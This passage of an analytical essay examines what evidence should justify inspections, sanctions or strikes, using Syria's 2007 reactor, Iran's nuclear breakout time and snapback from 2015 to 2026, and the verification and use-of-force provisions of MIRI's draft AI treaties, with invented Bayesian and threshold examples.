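American agencies were slower to reach a conclusion about Syria. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), unnamed officials described how the evidence developed. By 2003 the agencies thought North Korean nuclear specialists were working with Syria, but they did not know where or on what. In 2005 they learned of a project in the east of the country. Satellite images then revealed a large building near the Euphrates, at a place the Americans called Al Kibar. From above it did not look like a reactor, because it had no visible cooling or ventilation system and no large electricity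 supply.

In the spring of 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of ground-level photographs, some taken inside the building. They showed a concrete reactor vessel with a steel lining, and openings for fuel and control rods arranged like those at Yongbyon, North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor. Others showed the building under construction, before Syria disguised its shape with thin outer walls and a false roof.

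Analysts compared the photographs with satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. Curveball's story had failed this kind of check. Suppose the prior probability of a reactor was 10 per cent. Suppose also that there was a 90 per cent chance of obtaining such photographs if the reactor existed, and a 0.5 per cent chance that someone would forge a set that passed these checks if it did not. The photographs would then have a likelihood ratio of 180 and raise the probability of a reactor to 95 per cent.

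The officials would not reveal who had taken the photographs. If Israel had supplied them, the Israeli and American conclusions about the reactor would not have been independent. But the match between the photographs and the satellite images would still have been valuable.

### "Reactor" and "weapons programme"

The agencies told Bush four things about the site, with different levels of confidence.

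| Judgement | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building contained a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low |

The officials believed the reactor was for weapons because it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. But a bomb programme also needs a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel and a way to turn the plutonium into a warhead, and the agencies had found neither.

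One official insisted that "low confidence" meant they had less direct evidence and were relying more on inference, not that they were less sure. An analyst might put the probability of a weapons programme at 85 per cent because she cannot think of another use for the reactor, or because she has read the bomb designers' letters. For a government that must decide immediately, the two estimates are equally good reasons to act. But if it has time to investigate, waiting is usually more valuable in the first case, because a new discovery could easily change the analyst's estimate.

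Not every public statement conveyed this distinction. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), published on the day of the briefing, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reported the low confidence level and noted that officials had given few details about why the reactor was unsuitable for research.

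It was easier to judge whether Syria had broken the rules than whether it intended to build a bomb. VOA quotes ElBaradei as saying that Syria had to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility to the IAEA. The evidence for an undeclared reactor was therefore strong evidence of a violation, and the United States could have used it to demand an inspection without proving what the reactor was for.

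### Why Israel struck and the United States did not

In his memoir *Decision Points*, Bush recalls that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the building. Bush refused, saying he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons programme. Cheney writes in his own memoir that he argued for an American strike and that nobody else at the meeting supported him.

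Bush preferred to use diplomacy, backed by the threat of force, to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor before it started. In the 2008 briefing, an official said that Israel considered a nuclear-armed Syria a threat to its existence and therefore thought "a different approach was required". Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The official said Israel had neither asked for American approval nor received it.

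The reactor's approaching start set a deadline for a strike, because bombing a reactor that has been running can scatter radioactive material, and this one was close to a major river. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house for the cooling water in early August, and satellites could not have seen any later step before the reactor started. The officials thought several weeks or months of testing were likely but had to assume it could start at any time. Syria would have needed much longer to produce and separate enough plutonium for a bomb, so the best opportunity for a strike would have ended well before the breakout time did.

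These differences could lead two governments to different thresholds, as an example with invented losses illustrates. Suppose a successful Syrian weapons programme would cause a loss of 100 for Israel and 40 for the United States, which was farther away and better able to deter Syria. A strike would cause either country a loss of 15 if the programme existed, mainly because of possible retaliation. If there was no programme, a strike would cause a loss of 40 for Israel and 60 for the United States, which had already invaded one Arab country on false intelligence. Diplomacy would cause a loss of 2 if there was no programme. If there was one, the loss would depend on the chance that diplomacy failed.

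| Chance that diplomacy fails | Israel's strike threshold | US strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | No evidence is enough |
| 50% | 52% | 92% |

If diplomacy has a 50 per cent chance of failing, Israel's expected loss from a real programme is 50. A strike would reduce it to 15, so $S$ is 35 and $E$ is 38, which gives a threshold of 52 per cent. At a posterior of 80 per cent, Israel should therefore strike and the United States should not, even if they agree about the evidence.

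The chance that diplomacy fails depends partly on the deadline. With a year left before the reactor started, that chance might have been 20 per cent, and Israel too should then have waited if the probability that its suspicion was correct was 80 per cent. With a few weeks left, negotiations could easily have taken too long. They would also have alerted Syria that its enemies knew about the reactor, which might have encouraged Syria to start it early or protect it with better air defences.

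The American and Israeli decisions also affected each other. A government that expects an ally to act takes less risk by holding back, because it is less likely that a real violation will go unstopped. The officials' account does not show that Bush was counting on an Israeli strike, but he knew that Israel considered his approach inadequate.

Israel and the United States reduced the risk of retaliation by keeping quiet after the strike. American officials said they had withheld the story for seven months because public confirmation would have put Syria under pressure to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a nuclear facility and did not retaliate. An attacker may therefore be able to reduce the loss from a strike by giving the other side a way to avoid escalation.

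### What the strike did to the evidence

Secrecy also made it harder for anyone else to check the claim. Syria blew up the remains of the building on 10 October 2007, buried the debris and built a new structure over the site. IAEA inspectors did not visit until June 2008. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, the inspectors found significant numbers of particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria said had come from the Israeli bombs. Syria then refused to discuss the site substantively.

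The IAEA took almost three years to reach a conclusion about the Syrian site. In April 2011 the agency denied that its director general had said the site was definitely a reactor (IAEA, 2011). The following month, it assessed that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, IAEA, 2011). Dawn reported that this was the agency's first official assessment to be so clear.

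The finding supports the American judgement about the reactor but does not settle whether Syria had a weapons programme. It is also not entirely independent, because the IAEA considered information from other governments as well as its own samples. An inspection before the strike would have given other countries much better evidence, but it would have been less useful to Bush, who was already confident that the building contained a reactor and was unsure only of its purpose.

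### Judging the decisions without relying on the outcome

Iraq's lack of weapons does not prove that the threshold for attacking it was too low, and Israel's threshold was not necessarily right just because Syria had a reactor and no war followed. A government that acts only when it is 95 per cent sure will still be wrong about one time in 20, if its estimates are accurate. The analysts' mistakes with the tubes and with Curveball would have been just as bad if American soldiers had later found biological weapons in a warehouse.

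The calm after the Syrian strike is also weak evidence about how risky it was. Suppose one official had put the chance of war at 10 per cent and another at 40 per cent. The absence of a war is only 1.5 times as probable on the first estimate as on the second, so it does little to show which official was right. Supporters of the strike often point out that Islamic State seized much of eastern Syria in 2014 and might have captured the reactor. Nobody could have known that in 2007, but it would have been reasonable to worry more generally about the security of nuclear material in Syria.

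Defenders of the intelligence on Iraq can argue that Saddam behaved as if he had weapons to hide. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy his stocks and stop nuclear work. The WMD Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but its interviews revealed a subtler influence. A Department of Energy analyst who had worked on the estimate said the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

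Another defence of the war is that the UN required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, so its failure to do so was a violation whether or not it had weapons. This legal argument is serious and could justify sanctions or more intrusive inspections. But the harm that an invasion could prevent depended on whether the weapons existed, and Iraq's failure to account for them was much weaker evidence that they existed than the administration claimed.

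Bush's restraint over Syria was easy to defend, because he had recently gone to war in Iraq on intelligence that proved false. Cheney thought that failing to act would weaken American warnings to other countries seeking nuclear weapons. In the threshold formula, that effect adds to the loss from a miss. But a mistaken strike would also have damaged American credibility, which adds to the loss from a false alarm.

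Israel's defenders argue that it could not safely wait for certainty about a weapons programme when the reactor might start within weeks. ElBaradei objected that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could establish what it was, and he criticised the United States for withholding its information until long afterwards. Israel could reply that an inspection would have alerted Syria and might have taken too long. That reply is stronger for the last few weeks before the strike than for the spring of 2007, when the photographs first arrived and the cooling system was unfinished.

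## Iran from 2015 to 2026: thresholds tied to breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a minimum breakout time, which is the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon. This was meant to avoid the kind of guesswork Israel faced over when Syria's reactor would start. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The limits would have kept breakout time to at least a year, and they were due to start expiring in January 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a former White House official said the year was meant to give other countries time to organise a response.

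### Where the year came from

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need less than 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) lists the deal's main limits. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, keep at most 300 kg of the enriched gas (containing about 203 kg of uranium), and use at most 5,060 first-generation centrifuges.

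A rough calculation shows why these limits added up to a year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Turning $F$ kg of feed into $P$ kg of product and $T$ kg of waste takes

$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in each. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Suppose each centrifuge does 0.9 units of work a year.

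| Starting material | Work needed for one weapon | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,360 units | 430 days |
| 3.67% | 1,460 units | 117 days |
| 20% | 290 units | 23 days |
| 60% | 62 units | 5 days |

The first row assumes the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and each later row assumes waste at the starting level of the row above. Iran's permitted stock was about a quarter of the 3.67 per cent uranium it needed for one weapon, and making up the rest from natural uranium brings the total time to about 354 days. Uranium at 60 per cent has already had nearly 99 per cent of the enrichment work done on it, so a large stock of it shortens the breakout time far more than a few thousand extra centrifuges would.

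The estimate covers only the production of weapons-grade uranium. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it, build an explosive device around it and fit the device to a missile. In 2015 US intelligence thought that these steps would also take about a year, but that Iran could do most of them while it was enriching.

The estimate also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. It measures the time to a single weapon, which would be a poor deterrent if Iran had never tested one.

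### How a year became a week

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Most of the later estimates come from American officials. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, gave one to Congress in 2023, as reported by The Express Tribune.

| Date | Time to produce material for one weapon | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
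| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2 to 3 months | Arms Control Association |
| 2018 | About 12 months | Kahl, looking back |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Kahl |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

The 2023 figure is longer than the 2022 figure even though Iran had not cut back its programme. Different assumptions about how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges may explain a difference of a few days. A few days hardly mattered when the breakout time was a year, but by 2022 the breakout time was itself only a few days.

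The rest of the work on a bomb did not speed up nearly as much. In April 2022 the State Department still estimated that it would take about a year, and in March 2023 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said several months, without explaining his assumptions. A government could therefore truthfully say that Iran was a week or a year away, depending on which steps it counted.

The right figure for setting the deadline depends on what the response can still stop. Centrifuge plants are large, and inspectors were visiting Iran's declared ones regularly. Once Iran had produced enough material for a bomb, it could have moved the material to a workshop nobody knew about. A government that could act only against the plants had about a week to act, while one confident of finding the workshop had much longer.

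### Snapback

The deal also had a procedure for bringing UN sanctions back, known as snapback. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) made it binding. It worked in four steps:

1. A state that was party to the deal notified the Security Council of an issue that it believed was "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. This started a 30-day clock. If no member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
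3. To pass, that resolution needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
4. If the Council did not pass it, the old sanctions returned when the 30 days ended.

Russia or China can normally veto sanctions, but in this case the UN Security Council was voting on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so a veto could only help to bring them back. The United States, Britain or France could have started the countdown to restoring sanctions and then vetoed the only resolution that would stop it.

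The clause set a very low evidence threshold. A state needed only to believe that Iran was breaking the deal and did not have to wait for the IAEA to agree, so the most suspicious party could act alone. If four governments each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that Iran was cheating, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one would do so.

A low threshold makes sense if the response is easy to undo. Suppose that restoring sanctions avoids a loss of 20 if Iran is cheating, and that restoring them by mistake causes a loss of 10 because the Council lifts them again within months. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 20), or 33 per cent. If mistaken sanctions last for years and cause a loss of 40, the threshold rises to 40/(40 + 20), or 67 per cent.

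Sanctions restored under the clause are hard to reverse, because lifting them takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. One government could therefore bring them back and keep them in place, so the higher threshold may be closer to the right one.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued, in a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change this. Most Council members disagreed. The remaining parties later described the resolution as still "fully in force", according to a report to the UN Security Council. The dispute was about who could start the snapback process, so better evidence about Iran's behaviour would not have settled it.

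Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes on 19 September. Nine members voted against and two abstained, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto. A second attempt a week later failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

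Iran, Russia and China called the European notice invalid, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and not completed the deal's dispute procedure. The IAEA's board nevertheless treats the old resolutions as applying again from 28 September 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

There was little doubt that Iran had exceeded the limits, since its last known stock of enriched uranium was almost 50 times the permitted amount. It was harder to decide whether Iran still owed the Europeans compliance after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions.

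Thirty days was a short time when Iran's breakout time was a year, but by 2022 Iran could have produced enough material for a weapon within that period. The clause was also due to expire with the resolution in October 2025. This gave the Europeans a reason to use it before then that was unrelated to whether Iran was seeking a bomb.

### What was known in June 2025

By the time Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the evidence of Iran's capability was excellent. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). About 42 kg of uranium at 60 per cent contains 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock was enough for ten if Iran enriched it further. No other party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had enriched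 uranium to that level.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to help the agency explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Neither finding meant that Iran was building a weapon.

The evidence of intent was much weaker and mixed. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In a public 2025 assessment, US intelligence agencies said that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the programme. In earlier assessments, they had also said that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device,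 but they dropped that sentence during 2024. They could have dropped it because of new research in Iran, or only because they had become less certain.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the day of the attack that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps months. Such steps would have been strong evidence of intent, but outsiders could not check his claim.

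Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was only modest evidence that it intended to build a bomb. Power reactors need far less enrichment, and a state that wanted a bomb would probably produce such uranium. But a state that wanted something to trade for sanctions relief might also produce it. In 2020 the Arms Control Association argued that Iran's early breaches fitted the second motive, because Iran announced them in advance and could reverse them. Suppose a state seeking a bomb had a 90 per cent chance of building up such a stock, and a state seeking leverage had a 60 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a prior probability of 10 per cent that Iran wanted a bomb to only 14 per cent.

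### Why a short breakout time makes capability matter more

If Iran needed a year to produce the material for a bomb, other states could wait for signs that it had decided to build one, but if it needed only a week, those signs might come too late. A shorter breakout time therefore increases the danger even if nobody has learned anything new about Iran's intentions.

An invented example shows how much this changes the strike threshold. Suppose the loss is 100 if Iran builds a bomb, and 30 if it decides to build one but other states respond in time. Striking before any decision causes a loss of 40 if Iran would never have built a bomb, and 50 if it would have, because bombing only delays the programme. Continuing to inspect and watch is assumed to cause no loss if Iran never decides to build a bomb.

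| Breakout time | Chance of responding in time | Probability of intent needed for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 95% | No evidence is enough |
| One month | 60% | 83% |
| One week | 30% | 58% |
| None | 0% | 44% |

In the first row, striking early makes no sense because waiting is safer even if Iran certainly wants a bomb. In the last two rows, the threshold is far lower, but a government still has to believe that Iran is roughly as likely as not, or more likely, to build one. Two officials who agreed on how much uranium Iran had could still have disagreed about a strike. One who accepted the American assessment might have put the chance of a bomb at 10 or 20 per cent and opposed a strike, while one who believed Netanyahu's claim might have put it at 80 per cent and supported one.

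The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that the breakout measure could be used to justify a strike, and that a strike might drive Iran to seek a bomb as a deterrent. If that risk adds 15 to the loss from a mistaken strike, the threshold for a one-week breakout rises from 58 to 65 per cent.

### After the strikes

Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but also ended near-daily inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

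In September, while the snapback process was under way, Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. It cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium.

In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Iran might have been using the vehicles to move the uranium, or to clear rubble or reinforce the tunnels.

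American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again and a wider war began.

The breakout argument was harder to apply to this attack than to the one in June 2025. The known enrichment plants were already disabled, and in March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. But nobody could verify where the uranium was, and a small hidden plant might have been enough to enrich it to weapons grade. The case for striking therefore depended more on what the attackers could not observe, so their prior beliefs about Iran mattered more.

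A ceasefire followed in April. In June a memorandum called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium at a minimum, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The agreement soon broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 December the talks were still deadlocked and American forces were blockading Iranian ports, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported.

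The IAEA could verify very little by then. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant twice in the previous three months, but Iran had given them no information about the status of its other declared facilities, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

| | Last known position | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to up to 60% | 440.9 kg | Amount and location unverified |
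| Less enriched uranium gas | 8,599.6 kg | Amount and location unverified |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025, never inspected | Exact location unknown |
| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | Number unknown |

The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency had planned to inspect the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. By November 2026 it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

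Another site, Pickaxe Mountain, raises the same kind of question as A's building by the dam. Researchers at the think tank CSIS saw signs of construction inside its tunnels. According to a September report by Iran International, they said the site could be a centrifuge assembly plant, an enrichment plant or a protected place for other nuclear work, but that there wasn't enough public evidence to tell which.

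On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new measures, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

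Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than it would have been before the strikes. Iran says safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, and it has accused the United States and Israel of using inspectors' findings as cover for attacks. A complying state might also refuse to reveal where its surviving uranium is if it expected another attack. If 95 per cent of violators and 80 per cent of complying states would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of diversion from 30 per cent to only 34 per cent.

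### Was the threshold too low?

Critics of the June 2025 strikes can point out that neither the US government nor the IAEA had publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment. The US government's public assessment was that Iran was not building a bomb, and the non-compliance finding was about a failure to cooperate. Inspectors were about to visit the new plant. Even if Iran had made enough material for a weapon in a week, it would probably have needed months to build one. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances, and the Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal.

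The best argument for the strikes is that clear evidence of intent might have come too late. A few leaders could have decided in secret to build a weapon. Iran had run a weapons programme before and had not explained the material at undeclared sites. It had also kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops for four years, so it might have had centrifuges that they had not counted. If Israel had waited for proof, Iran could have moved the uranium beyond the reach of any strike.

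That argument is a strong reason not to tolerate a one-week breakout time for long, but a weaker reason to strike on 13 June. Iran's breakout time had already been about one or two weeks for three years, and no one has shown that Iran produced weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in that time. The case for striking on that date therefore depends mostly on Israel's claim about recent weapons work.

Later events do little to settle the dispute. Iran had not shown that it had a bomb by December 2026, but we would expect that whether the strikes had stopped it or it had never meant to build one. In March 2026 Grossi said that the agency had never had information indicating a structured programme to build a weapon, presumably leaving aside the period before 2003. His statement is some evidence against Israel's claim, though inspectors had not been looking where a small weapons team would be likely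 to work.

Later evidence is more useful for judging what the strikes achieved. If more than 200 kg of the 60 per cent uranium survived, Iran still had enough for at least four weapons after further enrichment. The strikes also ended the IAEA's continuous knowledge of the stock, and a government should count that loss whether or not Iran was guilty. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months later, which suggests they didn't think the first campaign had solved the problem. But the second war isn't good evidence that the first strikes were likely to escalate, because the attackers chose to start it.

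If inspectors find all 440.9 kg under the rubble, they can rule out that Iran diverted any of it, but not that Iran planned to use it in a bomb. Iranian documents or credible defectors might show what the leadership had decided by June 2025. A future Iranian bomb would not prove that the leadership had decided to build one by then, because it might have made that decision only after the strikes.

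## Evidence standards in proposed AI agreements

Under the 2015 deal with Iran, a single government could bring back UN sanctions if it believed Iran was in serious breach. Two draft AI treaties would go much further, letting a single government sabotage or bomb a data centre if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The drafters offer the treaty as an illustration and admit that they are not versed in international law. In November 2025 a team at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*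 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which keeps much of the treaty's wording but changes the governing council and puts the United States and China in charge. No government has adopted either draft.

### What each response would require

Both drafts ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. A country that suspects another of breaking these rules can respond in several ways.

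| Response | Book's draft treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any member's concern | Any member's concern |
| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" and a majority of a 15-member council | "Credible information" and the consent of both the United States and China |
| Switching off declared chips | Monitoring cannot give "sufficient assurance" of permitted use | The same, but either country can veto it |
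| Council call for sanctions | A majority finds a violation | Both countries find a violation |
| Sabotage or military force | "Credible evidence", as judged by the state that acts | The same |

A country that receives a request for clarification must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the council approves a challenge inspection, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. During that day, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

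The change of council can make a mild response harder than the most severe one. If A and B are the United States and China, A needs B's consent to inspect the building by the dam but no consent to bomb it. Scher and colleagues argue that the two countries are essential to any agreement and that the council should reflect their power. They also expect each country to rely mainly on its own intelligence. But intelligence agencies can't open the building and examine its chips, which is why A wanted an inspection.

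### Making a violation easier to prove

In the hypothetical agreement between A and B, the building by the dam was legal, so A had to work out what the chips inside were computing. Under these drafts, 10,000 undeclared chips would be a violation even if they were only running weather simulations. Heat and cooling equipment are much better evidence of an undeclared data centre than of a forbidden training run, so this rule would make A's remote observations far more useful. The small size limit also gives A more time to detect a violation, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their capacity would need about five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, compared with about three days for the 10,000 chips by the dam.

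Under both drafts, unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". State A would therefore not have to prove the intent of state B's leaders. American agencies could not establish intent in the case of Syria's reactor.

The presumption is a sensible basis for an inspection or a pause, because A can rarely observe the purpose of a run, but it is a poor basis for force. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they note that DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about four times the limit. If one undeclared run in ten were a serious attempt at superintelligence, then even proof of a run would imply only a 10 per cent probability of such an attempt, while a strike in the original ladder required 77.6 per cent. That fraction might rise, since better methods will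 let runs of the same size produce more capable models, but A would have to estimate it, and the presumption lets A act without doing so.

The drafts reverse the burden of proof for chips that B has declared. B must switch them off if the monitoring cannot show that they are doing permitted work. If "sufficient assurance" meant being 95 per cent sure of compliance, B would have to pause the chips at a 5 per cent probability of a violation, far below the 18.9 per cent in A's ladder. A 5 per cent threshold could still be right, because B would take less offence at a pause under a rule it had accepted in advance than at an accusation. To justify that threshold, the extra loss from a mistaken pause would have to fall from 7 to about 1.6.

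### Does "credible evidence" mean the same thing for every response?

Scher and colleagues define 20 terms at the start of their agreement, but "credible information" and "credible evidence" are not among them. Readers might guess that "evidence" has to be stronger than "information", but they could not tell by how much.

"Credible" is also a poor word choice, because it usually means that a source is reliable or a document is genuine. Iraq's order for aluminium tubes was credible in this sense, but it was weak evidence of a nuclear programme.

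Both drafts also set the same standard, "credible evidence", for actions as different as cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military attacks. We can add cyber sabotage to A's ladder, between the pause and the strike, with an invented loss of 20 if B is complying and 22 if it is violating the agreement. The threshold is then 60 per cent for sabotage and 85 per cent for a strike. At a posterior of 70 per cent, the expected loss is 21.4 for sabotage and 28.5 for a strike, yet both drafts would allow either action on the same evidence.

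If lawyers defined "credible evidence" strictly enough for bombing, A would have to wait too long before using sabotage, while a definition loose enough for sabotage would permit strikes that do more harm than good. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the agreement from May 2026, makes the problem worse by listing trade restrictions and visa bans among the actions that credible evidence would justify. In the full text, these are steps a country should normally try before using force.

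The best defence of the drafts is that evidence is not the only condition. Any action must also be "necessary and proportionate", and force must be a last resort. These conditions capture part of the threshold formula. A strike is unnecessary if a milder response would work nearly as well ($S$ is small), and disproportionate if it does too much damage ($E$ is large). However, a government can easily judge both conditions as if its suspicion were correct. Bombing may look proportionate to a real attempt at superintelligence and still be wildly disproportionate to a 30 per cent chance of one. The drafts would be much safer if they required governments to account for the chance of error when judging proportionality.

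### Speed, last resort and later review

Scher and colleagues cite the pace of AI development as the reason for their deadlines. They give a country five days to answer a request for clarification, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten, and they suspect that even five may be too long. They hope that a fast procedure will persuade countries to wait for a ruling before resorting to force.

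If the council votes on the day it receives a request and inspectors need a week on site, A would have a report 13 days after its first complaint if it asked B for an explanation first, or eight days after if it went straight to an inspection. For the 49-day run considered earlier, with a response lead time of ten days, the chance that waiting lets a violation succeed is 34 per cent with the explanation and 21 per cent without it. The official who put the probability of a violation at 26.9 per cent should prefer a pause once that chance passes 32 per cent, so the extra five days spent waiting for B's letter would be enough to change her best response.

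The 24-hour rule is less strict than it looks. B could not remove 10,000 chips in a day while foreign officials watched the gates. But it could send out a copy of the model over a cable, and the drafts mention searching only people and vehicles.

The last-resort rule has an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", in which a country may use force without first trying sanctions. Nearly every suspected training run is time-sensitive, so the exception could apply in most of the cases that matter. The rule would then not bind a government when it had the least time to check its evidence.

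Scher and colleagues rely on later review to discourage abuse. The council examines each use of force and can penalise the country responsible if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. A government that expects this review has a reason to check its evidence carefully. But their council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft is stronger here because eight of the 15 members could make the finding.

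Neither draft requires the attacker to reveal its evidence. The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and commit to stopping once those conditions are met. Israel could have met these requirements in 2007 without showing anyone a photograph of the Syrian reactor. Giving the evidence to the agency in confidence would protect most sources and let the council review it.

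Members also promise not to retaliate against "measured" protective actions. If every country kept that promise, a strike would be less likely to start a war, so a state would need less evidence to justify striking. But the promise covers attacks based on credible evidence, even if the attacker is wrong. A country that had fully complied would be expected to accept the destruction of its data centre because photographs had convincingly suggested a violation. It would probably dispute that the attack was measured, and its promise would then do little to prevent retaliation.

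Many treaties leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues argue for stating it explicitly, along with the conditions for using force, because clear consequences deter violators and explicit conditions make the power harder to misuse. Both are good reasons to make the conditions precise, but "credible evidence" is one of the least precise phrases in the agreement.

### How voting rules act as thresholds

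A vote on an inspection also sets an evidence threshold, because each council member needs a certain amount of evidence before it will agree. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, requires at least 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 council members vote within 12 hours to stop it, which they may do only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

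To compare these rules, suppose the members of each council agree on the probability of a violation but disagree on how high it must be to justify an inspection. The most willing member would support an inspection at almost any probability, the most reluctant would require 50 per cent, and the other members' thresholds are spread evenly in between. Suppose also that the suspected country does not sit on the council.

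| Rule | Members whose support is enough | Probability at which an inspection goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 11 of 41, by not voting to stop it | About 13% |
| Book's draft treaty | 8 of 15 | About 27% |
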